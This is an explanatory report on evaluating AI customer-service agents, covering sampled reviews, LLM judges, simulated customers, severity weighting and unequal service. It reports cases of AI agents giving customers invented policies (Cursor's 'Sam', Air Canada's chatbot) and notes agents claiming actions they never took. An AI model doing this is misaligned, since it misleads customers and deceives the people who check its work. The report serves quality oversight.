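For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 phone calls between taxpayers and IRS employees, drawn at random from nearly 3.8 million recorded between February and May 2025. Service was poor in 52 of the 200 calls (26%), and nine of those had more than one fault.

| Fault | Times the auditors found it |
|---|---|
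| Call dropped, disconnected or never transferred | 22 |
| Too long on hold | 20 |
| Wrong information | 14 |
| Rudeness, jargon or background noise | 7 |

Employees were courteous in more than 96% of the calls, so a reviewer who checked only for courtesy would have found at most seven of the 52. In nine calls, the employee promised to transfer the taxpayer, but the call ended without a transfer.

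The auditors took 100 calls from each of two departments and found poor service in 18% of the first department's calls and 34% of the second's. The second department gets more calls, so the estimate for both is 28%, or about 1 million calls. This estimate is rough, as the 95% confidence interval for the second department alone runs from about 507,000 to 1.14 million calls.

The IRS also reviews its own calls, and its annual reports from October 2020 to July 2025 repeatedly list the same kinds of faults. Managers had to assign training or other remedies, but the rules didn't require anyone to check that these were completed or adequate.

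A firm can review an AI agent's conversations in the same way. But the auditors heard only about one call in 19,000, and a sample that small can't reveal rare faults or small differences between two versions of an agent.

### Building an AI judge

An AI judge can read every conversation. Gupta and colleagues at Nubank describe how the bank built judges for its agent that traces missing cards. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent collected a full delivery address before sending a new card. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures labelled each sample conversation and explained their decisions, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

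The first instructions for the address judge were about 12 lines long. They led the judge to fail agents for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card, or had confirmed that the new card should go to the address on file. A second language model then reviewed the judge's errors alongside the analysts' explanations and proposed changes, over about 500 rounds. The final instructions are about 80 lines long. The judge first has to decide whether the customer needs a new card, whether the bank will deliver a physical one, and whether it is going to the address on file. The judge checks what the agent asked for only if the card is going elsewhere.

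Nubank used 70% of the labelled conversations to revise the AI judge's instructions and kept the other 30% for the final test. A judge tested on the same conversations used to revise its instructions would look more accurate than it is.

| What the judge checked | Labelled conversations | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Accuracy with first instructions | Accuracy with revised instructions |
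|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collection of the delivery address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of card delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a fifth judge, which checked whether the agent had completely resolved the problem. This check is the closest to what a resolution rate is supposed to measure.

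The address judge's accuracy is the highest in the table but also the least certain, because the judge was tested on only 27 conversations. It got 24 right, while always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 96%. The paper reports a margin of error of zero, but this means only that the result was the same each time the researchers repeated the test.

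### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers can agree often simply because most conversations are good. Cohen's kappa (*κ*) allows for this:

***κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)**

Here *o* is the share of conversations on which the reviewers agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two reviewers passes 90 conversations out of 100, and they give the same answer on 88. If they had answered independently, both would have passed 81% and both would have failed 1%, so *e* is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

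Gupta and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.8 as a reason to trust the labels. They don't report kappa between the judges and the analysts, but the accuracies in the table imply four kappas between about 0.45 and 0.68 if each judge gave the two answers in the same proportions as the analysts.

The paper reports the agreement (kappa) between different language models judging card reissues. With the first instructions, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had a kappa of 0.00 because the smaller model gave the same answer for every conversation. With the revised instructions, their kappa rose to 0.745, and the highest for any pair of models was 0.950.

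Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. With the revised instructions, the smaller model judged 82% of these conversations correctly, and another model could agree with it almost perfectly by making the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues describe the scores as stable across vendors, but all seven models they list came from OpenAI, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They also don't report how often the three analysts agreed with one another, which would show whether the criteria were clear to people.

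### Nubank's live results

The paper reports live trials of five agents that Nubank built with help from its AI judges. The bank's self-service rate is similar to a containment rate.

| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | Agent's tNPS compared with employees' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
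| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The researchers attribute the one fall in self-service to temporary failures of the language model.

These are large gains, but they were not all due to the judges. The first card-delivery agent could only look up articles and transfer customers. Later versions could track a delivery and reissue a card, and these abilities would probably have pleased customers however the bank had tested the agent.

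The comparison with employees is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because employees probably get harder cases. Some later versions also transferred frustrated customers early, which can raise the agent's tNPS without improving service. These transfers are unlikely to explain most of the gain in card delivery, where the agent was keeping more customers instead of transferring them.

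Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the judges could predict customers' ratings. They compared changes in the failure rate measured by the judges with changes in tNPS across versions V0 to V10 of the card-delivery agent. The two best versions cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised tNPS by 37 points. A version that improved only slightly by the judges' criteria barely raised tNPS.

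This is better evidence than most firms have for their AI judges, but it comes from at most 11 versions of one agent, many of which shared the same improvements. The bank had also dropped versions that scored badly, so nobody knows how customers would have rated them. And tNPS doesn't detect wrong answers that customers believe, so a judge could predict tNPS well and still miss those errors.

### Correcting a judge's count

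*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges remain inaccurate even after developers optimise their instructions. If a firm knows how often its judge is wrong, though, it can correct the total. Suppose a judge flags 20% of conversations as failures. Tests against people's labels show that it catches 80% of real failures and clears 90% of good conversations, so it wrongly flags the other 10%. If *f* is the true failure rate, the flags are made up of 0.8 × *f* from real failures and 0.1 × (1 − *f*) from good conversations. Setting the sum equal to 0.2 gives:

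***f* = (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 14.3%**

The retailer used the same reasoning to correct its repeat-contact rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would flag 114 of the 143 failures and 86 good conversations, so 43% of its flags would be false alarms. Uncorrected counts also understate improvement. If the firm halved its failure rate from 14.3% to 7.1%, the share of flagged conversations would fall only from 20% to 15%.

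A more general method, called prediction-powered inference, also works for scores on a scale. The judge scores every conversation, and people score a random sample. The firm takes the judge's average for all conversations, then adds people's average for the sample minus the judge's average for the same sample. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all conversations. In the sample, it flags 23%, but people find failures in only 17%. The judge flags 6 points too many, so the estimate is 20% minus 6 points, or 14%. People's labels alone would have given 17%, because the sample happened to contain more bad conversations than usual.

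Using a judge doesn't always make the estimate more precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when a corrected count is more reliable than people's labels alone. The table applies standard formulas to the example above, in which the true failure rate is 14.3%. It assumes the judge scores all 70,000 of the retailer's contained conversations and people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

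| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| People's 200 labels alone | ±4.8 points |
| Judge's count, corrected with the formula | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weight for the judge | ±3.8 points |

The corrected count does worst here because 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. However, it lets a firm reuse old labels when the failure rate changes. Suppose the rate rises to 30%. The judge would flag 31% of conversations, and the formula would give the correct 30%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old difference of 5.7 points and give about 25%. Lee and colleagues show that existing methods of this kind can become biased when the labelled conversations differ from the new ones.

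The formula also fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new version of the agent makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge catches only half of its failures. If the true failure rate is now 25%, the judge still flags 20% of conversations, and the firm still reports 14.3%. The firm needs new labels from people after every important change to the agent or the judge.

### What a transcript can't show

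AI judges agree with human experts more on some criteria than on others. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers about suspicious payments and sends each case to the right team. Experts played customers and gave yes-or-no ratings, and GPT-4.1 rated conversations on the same criteria. GPT-4.1 and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance with rules, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.

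With yes-or-no ratings, 60% agreement may be no better than chance. Two raters who each said "yes" to three-quarters of conversations at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Chance may also inflate the lower agreement figures on objective criteria. If both raters said "yes" 80% of the time, 79% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.34. Atreya and colleagues don't report kappa, but they recommend that people check emotionally difficult cases.

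Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that AI judges can also be too generous. They asked 451 people to complete customer service tasks with an AI agent and rate the experience. As a judge, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, and overestimated their willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

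Transcripts leave out some facts. Suppose the retailer's agent tells two customers, in identical words, that their refunds are on the way, but only one refund arrives. A judge that reads only the transcripts has no basis for rating the two conversations differently. Even if it knew the returns policy and caught every other failure, it would miss the 3,000 unsent refunds that the retailer can find in its payment records.

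AI judges can fail to notice that a required action was never taken, even when a test records every action. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether simulated customers followed their instructions. The simulated customer skipped a required action in 54 telecoms conversations, and the judge found nothing wrong in 23 of them. In another test, a simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. An AI agent that says "I've cancelled your order" without cancelling it can mislead a judge in the same way.

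### How simulated customers work

To create a simulated customer, a developer gives a language model a private brief describing who the customer is, what they want, what they know and how they should behave. For example, the customer might give an order number only when the agent asks for it. The model then talks with the agent until the customer reaches their goal or gives up. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight without involving real customers.

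Test suites such as *τ-bench* combine simulated customers with an imaginary company's database. Seshadri and colleagues explain that an agent passes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and its messages contain all the information the task requires. An agent that promises a refund without entering it therefore fails, whereas a transcript alone may not reveal the mistake.

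Jain and Sandhu ran 375 tasks from newer versions of the suite with an agent built on GPT-5.5, changing only the language model that played the customer.

| Kind of company | Tasks | Lowest success rate with any of seven simulated customers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

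Averaged over the four kinds of company, the success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A firm that tested two versions of its agent with different simulated customers could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement in the agent. The researchers ran each task only once with each customer, so some of the variation is chance, but the 30-point gap in retail is too large to be chance alone.

The simulated customers broke their own rules in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened by stating its name and phone number, so the agent never had to ask. These slips hardly changed the success rate, but the agent took about one fewer action per successful conversation, so the test was easier than its developers had intended.

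*CirrusBench* avoids simulated customers by replaying what real customers wrote in support tickets from Alibaba's cloud service. An AI judge compares each of the agent's replies with the solution in the original ticket. If the agent takes a different path, another check decides whether the real customer's next message still makes sense, and the test stops if it doesn't. GPT-5 was the most successful model tested. On the first attempt, it solved 23.8% of the tasks that didn't require tools and 16.7% of those that did. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do much better.

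Scores this low also reflect how the test works. An agent with a different but valid solution may fail because its answer doesn't match the ticket. The judge was right on 91.5% of 141 replies that experts had labelled, but its errors can add up over a long conversation. If it wrongly rejected 8.5% of correct replies, a perfect agent would get through five steps without a rejection only 64% of the time. The test also used only tickets that ended in a solution, so it leaves out the cases that human staff couldn't solve.

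Developers can inflate scores by accident. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results because its example file contained tasks from the test. The tasks can also be wrong. Sierra, which maintains the TAU-bench suite, has corrected many of the original tasks. Sierra also reports that voice agents do worse than text agents, especially with realistic background noise, often because they mishear a name or email address. A firm that tests its agent in text therefore shouldn't expect the same results by phone.

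### Comparing simulated customers with real people

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of 165 retail and airline tasks when real people were the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, completing 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one. Real people sometimes lost their temper, and 15% of their messages were polite and 29% were short. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short.

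Telling a model to act like a real person may not make it more realistic overall. In a small experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to copy habits they had observed in people. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

People and the automatic check also disagreed about which conversations had succeeded. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of the failed conversations probably contained valid solutions that the check didn't recognise. But people can also believe that an agent has done something when it hasn't, so their judgement isn't always more accurate than the check.

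Simulated customers can make an agent look worse or better than it does with real people. Seshadri and colleagues selected tasks that a GPT-4o agent had never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer, and found that it completed 30.8% of them with people in the United States. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Five attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty, so chance may account for part of both gaps. The simulations also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average error of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

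The choice of simulated customer can change which agent scores highest. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models could sell products to two simulated customers, GPT-4o and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The correlation between the models' scores with the two customers was only 0.24 in English and 0.57 in Chinese, so the two customers do not seem to measure the same skill. In Chinese, a small model called GLM-4-9B came first with the trained customer but was well behind the leaders with GPT-4o.

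The English figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 models with similar scores. The true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.67. The result also concerns sales, where the customer has a reason to resist. Simulated customers might produce more similar results when playing someone who wants a refund. A low correlation also doesn't show which simulated customer was more realistic. The researchers favour their own, partly because it acted as the salesperson by mistake in only 8.8% of its messages, compared with 17.4% for GPT-4o.

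The same study shows why a firm has to check its judge and its simulated customers separately. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.86 with ratings by eight people who read 2,000 of the conversations, so they matched human opinion closely. But both the people and the software were rating conversations with simulated customers. If those customers are easier to please than real ones, even a perfect judge will give the agent too high a score.

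NatWest's results also depended on who played the customer. Atreya and colleagues built about 3,000 simulated customers from records of real phone calls. In tests with these customers, the agent classified cases 20% to 31% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the language model. When experts played the customers, the improvement was 16%. The two tests may have used different cases, so the difference may not be entirely due to who played the customer.

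Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then people for a smaller set of tasks. The retailer could run 2,000 simulated conversations with each of ten versions of its agent, then ask people to test the best two on easy and hard problems of every kind. If people's results put those two in the opposite order, the retailer should trust them over the simulation and find out what the simulated customers did differently.

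## Do averages hide rare harms and unequal service?

A firm that tests two versions of its AI agent usually keeps the one with the better average. But an average can stay high while a few customers lose a lot of money, or while one group gets much worse service than the rest.

Suppose 60,000 of the invented retailer's 70,000 contained conversations are in English and 10,000 are in Spanish. The agent solves 75% of the problems in English and 50% of those in Spanish, which gives the usual total of 50,000 solved, or 71%. If the Spanish figure fell to 40%, another 1,000 customers a month would go without a solution, but the overall rate would fall only to 70%. Rare losses are even harder to see in an average. If 70 customers each lost $500 and all of them changed their rating from 5 to 1, the average rating across all 70,000 conversations would fall by 0.004 points.

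An accurate average can still mislead. In June 2025, the US Social Security Administration's phone line had an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold for an employee waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency's inspector general found its published phone figures accurate, according to the agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*. But the average leaves out the time people wait for a callback, and about three-quarters of callers wait for one, a policy expert told AARP. If those callers were counted as waiting zero minutes and the other quarter waited 64.5, the average would be about 16 minutes.

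### Two invented policies

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and was still asking for the money in February. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted on 8 February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

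Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the tribunal's total for the two tickets is C$10 less than the sum of the prices it lists. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

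The second case did involve an AI agent. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. Some contacted support and got an email from the agent, "Sam". According to eWeek, Sam told one user that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule. The user posted about it on Reddit, and the company corrected the answer there three hours later, Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports.

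Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number. According to The Register's account, reposted as Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the logouts apparently came from a software fault that arose on slow connections. Customers who believed Sam therefore had no reason to report the fault. Cursor refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

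The table shows when common measures could have caught each error. The timings follow from the published accounts, not from the companies' own data.

| Measure | Air Canada | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Never, as the chat ended without an employee | Never, if the customer didn't ask for a person |
| Satisfaction survey | Probably not at first, as Moffatt believed the answer | Perhaps the same day, but low ratings could look like dislike of the rule |
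| Repeat contacts | The same day, when Moffatt phoned about the discount | As soon as customers wrote back about the logouts |
| Check of promised refunds | When the airline refused to pay | Never, as Sam promised no action |
| Comparison of answers with company policy | The same day | The same day |
| Complaints | Within weeks, from Moffatt's emails | When the user posted in public |

The repeat contact in the Air Canada case would have been easy to misread because Moffatt phoned to find out how large the discount would be, which looked like an ordinary follow-up. Only someone who had also read the chat could have spotted the error. The refund application came six days later, too late to count as a repeat contact within 72 hours. A firm that excludes contacts its agent asked for would not have counted the application even if it had come sooner.

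Comparing answers with company policy was the only check that could have caught both errors on the first day. A mystery shopper with a script about a bereavement could have found Air Canada's error even earlier. Scripts would have helped less at Cursor, because the logouts were new, unless one happened to include a question about using two computers.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Checking every answer this way is expensive, so a firm may have people review a random sample. Suppose they read 3,000 of the retailer's 70,000 contained conversations and find no severe failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e* to the power of −*np* when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

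**Upper limit of the failure rate = 3 / *n***

If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no severe failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 70 severe failures a month. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of samples that size would contain a severe failure. To lower the limit to 0.01%, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a severe failure.

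Reviewers will therefore often find no severe failures in a sample even when the agent is harming customers. If the agent caused 14 severe failures a month, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. If reviewers found one, the upper limit on the severe failure rate would rise to about 0.16%, or 110 a month.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every severe failure they read. If they caught only half, there could still be as many as 140 severe failures a month even when they found none in a sample of 3,000. The limits are also much looser for small groups. If 1% of the retailer's conversations are with customers who use a screen reader (software that reads text aloud), the sample will contain only about 30 of those conversations. Even if none of the 30 contained a failure, the failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

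### Extra reviews for risky conversations

Reviewers will find a greater number of severe failures if they concentrate on conversations where such failures are likely. The retailer could flag conversations where the agent refused or promised a large sum, closed an account, or cited a rule that isn't in the company's documents. It could also flag any mention of a death, an illness or a lawyer, which would have caught Moffatt's chat. A sudden rise in questions on one topic, as happened at Cursor, is also a good reason to read more conversations.

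Suppose 7,000 of the 70,000 conversations meet these criteria and contain 63 of the month's 70 severe failures. The retailer randomly selects 2,000 of these conversations and 1,000 of the others to review.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Severe failures found | Conversations each review represents | Estimated severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 3.5 | 63 |
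| Not flagged | 63,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Total | 70,000 | 3,000 | 18 | | 63 |

A simple random sample of the same size would have included about three failures, too few to learn much about their causes. But the retailer has to weight the results, as it did when it phoned customers who had stopped replying. Without weights, it would take 18 failures in 3,000 reviews to mean a failure rate of 0.6%, or 420 a month, six times the true number.

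The weighted estimate of 63 is close to the truth, but the zero in the second row is weak evidence. By the rule of three, it is consistent with up to 189 severe failures among the 63,000 unflagged conversations. If the 1,000 reviews had included one of the seven real failures there, it would have added 63 to the estimate. Concentrating on risky conversations is a good way to find failures to fix, but if the retailer mainly wants to show that the total is low, it needs to review more ordinary ones.

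The ordinary sample is also the only way to catch risks nobody thought to flag. When reviewers find a severe failure in that sample, the retailer can add the failure's features to the next month's flagging criteria.

### Weighing severity

The firm has to define severe failures before reviewers can count them. It can record how much money and time the customer lost, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and whether the firm may have broken the law. The examples below are invented.

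| Failure | Money lost | Time lost | Reversible? | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives the wrong delivery day | None | Half a day at home | No, but the harm is small | Low |
| Agent wrongly refuses a refund | $80 | Two hours | Yes, if the firm finds the customer | Moderate |
| Agent gives a customer's address to a stranger | Hard to price | Unknown | No | High |

Money and time are fairly easy to combine. If the firm values an hour of a customer's time at $20, a refused $80 refund that also took up two hours costs the customer $120. But $80 may be a week's food for some customers, so the firm should also record obvious hardship. Irreversible harms, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, are better recorded separately because no later payment can undo them.

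Errors are also easier to reverse when the firm finds them early. Air Canada could have refunded Moffatt within days at little cost. Instead, the dispute lasted 15 months, and the tribunal's award covered the fare difference, interest and fees, but not the time Moffatt spent on the dispute.

The firm should record its legal risk separately from the harm to the customer. A passenger who got the same wrong answer as Moffatt but didn't go to the tribunal would have lost just as much. If legal risk were part of the harm score, failures would count for less when customers were unlikely to sue.

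The law also varies by place and changes over time. The Air Canada decision came from a small-claims case in one Canadian province and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents it as the moment when firms' liability became clear. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect customers of AI services with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A missed transfer may then create a legal problem for the firm as well as waste the customer's time.

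Some firms will want to combine all this into one score. Suppose the retailer tests two versions of its agent on equal numbers of customers and gives each minor failure one point, so a lower score is better.

| Version | Minor failures | Severe failures | Score if a severe failure counts as 50 | Score if a severe failure counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| B | 400 | 10 | 900 | 1,400 |

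Version B wins with the first weight and version A with the second. The two tie when a severe failure counts as much as 75 minor ones. A manager who sees only the final scores can't tell that the result depends on the weight, or object to the weight chosen. The retailer should report both counts and the weight at which the decision changes, so that whoever picks a version has to decide whether avoiding 600 minor failures justifies eight more severe ones.

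### When customers accept poor service

Reviewers' severity ratings have an advantage over customers' ratings, because customers may judge the same treatment differently from one another. *Moving beyond Perceptions* (Bone, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) examines this among bank customers. A summary by Iowa State (2023), where one of the researchers works, describes three studies.

In the first study, nine male small-business owners in Los Angeles visited banks to ask for a loan of $60,000 to $70,000 for a fictional computer service business. Three were Black, three Hispanic and three white. The researchers chose men of similar age, height, build, attractiveness and education, and gave them identical clothes with a hidden camera in the shirt. The men completed a survey after each of the 69 visits. Overall satisfaction was similar in the three groups.

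In the videos, however, Black and Hispanic men often waited longer and got less time with the loan officer than white men. Officers shook hands and asked for the customer's name in 80% of meetings with white men, 63% with Black men and 66% with Hispanic men. They also gave white men an application form and information about fees more often.

The researchers analysed 26 of the videos, according to their account in InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*. If the percentages come from those 26, each group had about nine meetings, and the gap in handshakes is a difference of one or two meetings. The pattern across several kinds of treatment is therefore more convincing than any single figure.

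The other two studies tested whether people rate the same service differently. In one, 83 people watched a two-minute video of a very poor meeting from the first study without knowing the customer's race or ethnicity. Participants from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups judged it less harshly than white participants did. In the other, 240 people watched a good meeting and a bad one. The groups' ratings again differed for the bad meeting, but not significantly for the good one.

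The researchers attribute this to lower expectations among people who have often had poor service. The result for the good meeting supports their explanation, since people who gave higher marks to everything would probably have rated that meeting higher too. But the experiments compared groups and didn't change anyone's expectations, so they can't confirm the cause.

*Revealing and Mitigating Racial Bias and Discrimination in Financial Services* (Scott, Bone and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports three field studies and a laboratory experiment in which Black customers got worse treatment and worse loan offers than white customers. This time, Black customers also reported lower loyalty to the bank. Surveys can therefore detect some unequal treatment, perhaps depending on the questions.

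All of this research concerns human staff, but the same problem with surveys applies to AI agents. If the retailer's Spanish speakers are used to chatbots that barely understand them, they may rate a 50% success rate as generously as English speakers rate 75%. Equal satisfaction scores would then hide the gap. The retailer needs to compare outcomes, such as the share of correct refunds that arrived, and can use matched-pair tests to check whether language alone causes the gap.

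### Customers missing from the data

A service can also fail a whole group for months without its overall figures showing it. Attanasio reported in *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* (2026) that callers to Washington State's Department of Licensing who chose Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent. The voice used Spanish only for numbers, as in a wait of less than "tres" minutes. The published accounts don't establish that a language model ran the service, so this is evidence about an AI-voiced phone menu, not an AI agent.

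Maya Edwards, whose husband had called about a driving licence, posted a video of the problem on 29 July 2025. Few people noticed it until February 2026, when she called again, got the same voice and reposted the video. It reached 1.8 million views, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Couple asks WA DOL for Spanish speaker and gets a recording* (2026). When local reporters tested the line, the other language options were in English too. The department apologised and said its own staff had caused the error. It removed the foreign-language options from the phone system, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*, and later said it had fixed the fault.

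One test call in Spanish would have revealed the fault, but the department's ordinary data might not have shown it. A bilingual caller could hang up, call back and choose English, and would then be counted as an English-speaking customer. A caller who spoke only Spanish might give up or ask a relative to phone. Spokane Public Radio cites an estimate that about 263,000 Spanish speakers in Washington have limited English, but nobody has published how many of them called.

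The best evidence of unequal service by AI agents concerns dialect, such as the 11-point gap between speakers of two kinds of American English in the GPT-4o experiment. Evidence on age and disability is much thinner. KFF Health News reports that John McGing phoned the Social Security Administration for his son with an unusual question about avoiding overpayments. An AI chatbot gave him canned answers to general questions. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached an employee only when the chatbot malfunctioned. Many of the agency's callers are older or disabled, so poor service like this could do particular harm there, but one call can't show whether they fare worse than other callers.

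Many customers avoid a chatbot after a bad experience, so a group the agent serves badly can largely disappear from its data. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's customers who use screen readers try the agent, and it solves 400 of their problems. The other 600 phone an employee the next time they need help. The 400 it helped return with new problems, and it solves 300 of these. Its success rate with screen-reader users has risen from 40% to 75%, although it now helps fewer of them.

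To detect this, the retailer should compare the people who use the agent with all the people who need help. If screen-reader users account for 3% of its customers but only 1% of the agent's conversations, it should ask some of those who phone why they didn't use the chat. It should also count failed attempts to open the chat, and recruit testers who use screen readers, speak other languages or have different accents.

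The retailer may not know which customers belong to these groups, and many customers will not want to disclose a disability. It can ask in a voluntary survey and explain how it will use the answer. For language, it can use the customer's chosen setting, as long as it also samples conversations in which someone switched to English partway through.

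## How should a firm combine these measures?

The invented retailer's AI agent fails 20,000 customers a month without passing them to an employee. Of these, 12,000 give up, 5,000 believe wrong advice and 3,000 wait for refunds that the agent never sent. The retailer can use phone calls to find the customers who gave up, compare the agent's advice with company policy to find the errors, and check payment records for the missing refunds. It will learn most if it applies all three checks to the same conversations.

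### A monthly programme

The main part of the programme is a review of a random sample of 1,000 of the 70,000 contained conversations. A reviewer compares the agent's answer with company policy, checks the records for any action the agent promised, and phones the customer if the outcome is still unclear. If the agent solved 714 of the 1,000 problems, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.714 × 0.286 / 1,000), or 2.8 percentage points, so the true resolution rate is probably between 68.6% and 74.2%.

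Some customers won't answer the phone, so reviewers may not reach a verdict on every conversation. If they reach a verdict on only 600, the margin of error grows to 3.6 points. The estimate may also be biased if the missing cases differ from the rest. The retailer should report the number of missing verdicts next to the result.

The reviewers' verdicts also serve as the labels that correct the AI judge. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good conversations. Adding its scores for all 70,000 conversations to the 1,000 labels would then cut the margin of error from 2.8 to 2.2 points, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The retailer would need about 1,550 labels for the same precision without the judge. This gain is modest, so the judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

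The table lists the whole programme. The hours are rough guesses, and a firm should replace them with its own.

| Part | Error it covers | Monthly work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer | Read 1,000 conversations (6 minutes each) and phone 600 customers (5 minutes each) | 150 |
| Second review | Reviewers' mistakes or leniency | Judge 200 of the 1,000 again without seeing the first verdict | 20 |
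| Record checks | Promised actions that never happened | Compare every promise with payment and booking records by software, and look for causes of mismatches | 10 |
| Reviews of risky conversations | Rare, severe failures | Read 200 flagged conversations | 20 |
| Mystery shopping | Wrong answers to known problems, and unequal treatment | Run 200 scripts, score them and reverse their effects | 40 |
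| AI judge | Sudden changes in conversations that nobody reads | Score all 70,000 and maintain the judge's instructions | 10 |
| Complaint log | New kinds of failure | Read 600 complaints (2 minutes each) | 20 |
| Comparison with employees | Differences in case mix | Twice a year, send 1,000 randomly chosen customers straight to an employee | 20 |
| Total | | | 290 |

The total is a little less than two full-time jobs, or about 6% of the 5,000 hours that employees spend on the 30,000 escalated conversations at ten minutes each. Each comparison with employees takes 117 hours, because the agent would otherwise have contained 700 of the 1,000 conversations.

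The AI judge itself is cheap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of one verdict from a strong judge at $0.00156 for a text of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, 70,000 verdicts would cost about $110, or at most about $1,100 if the retailer's conversations were ten times as long.

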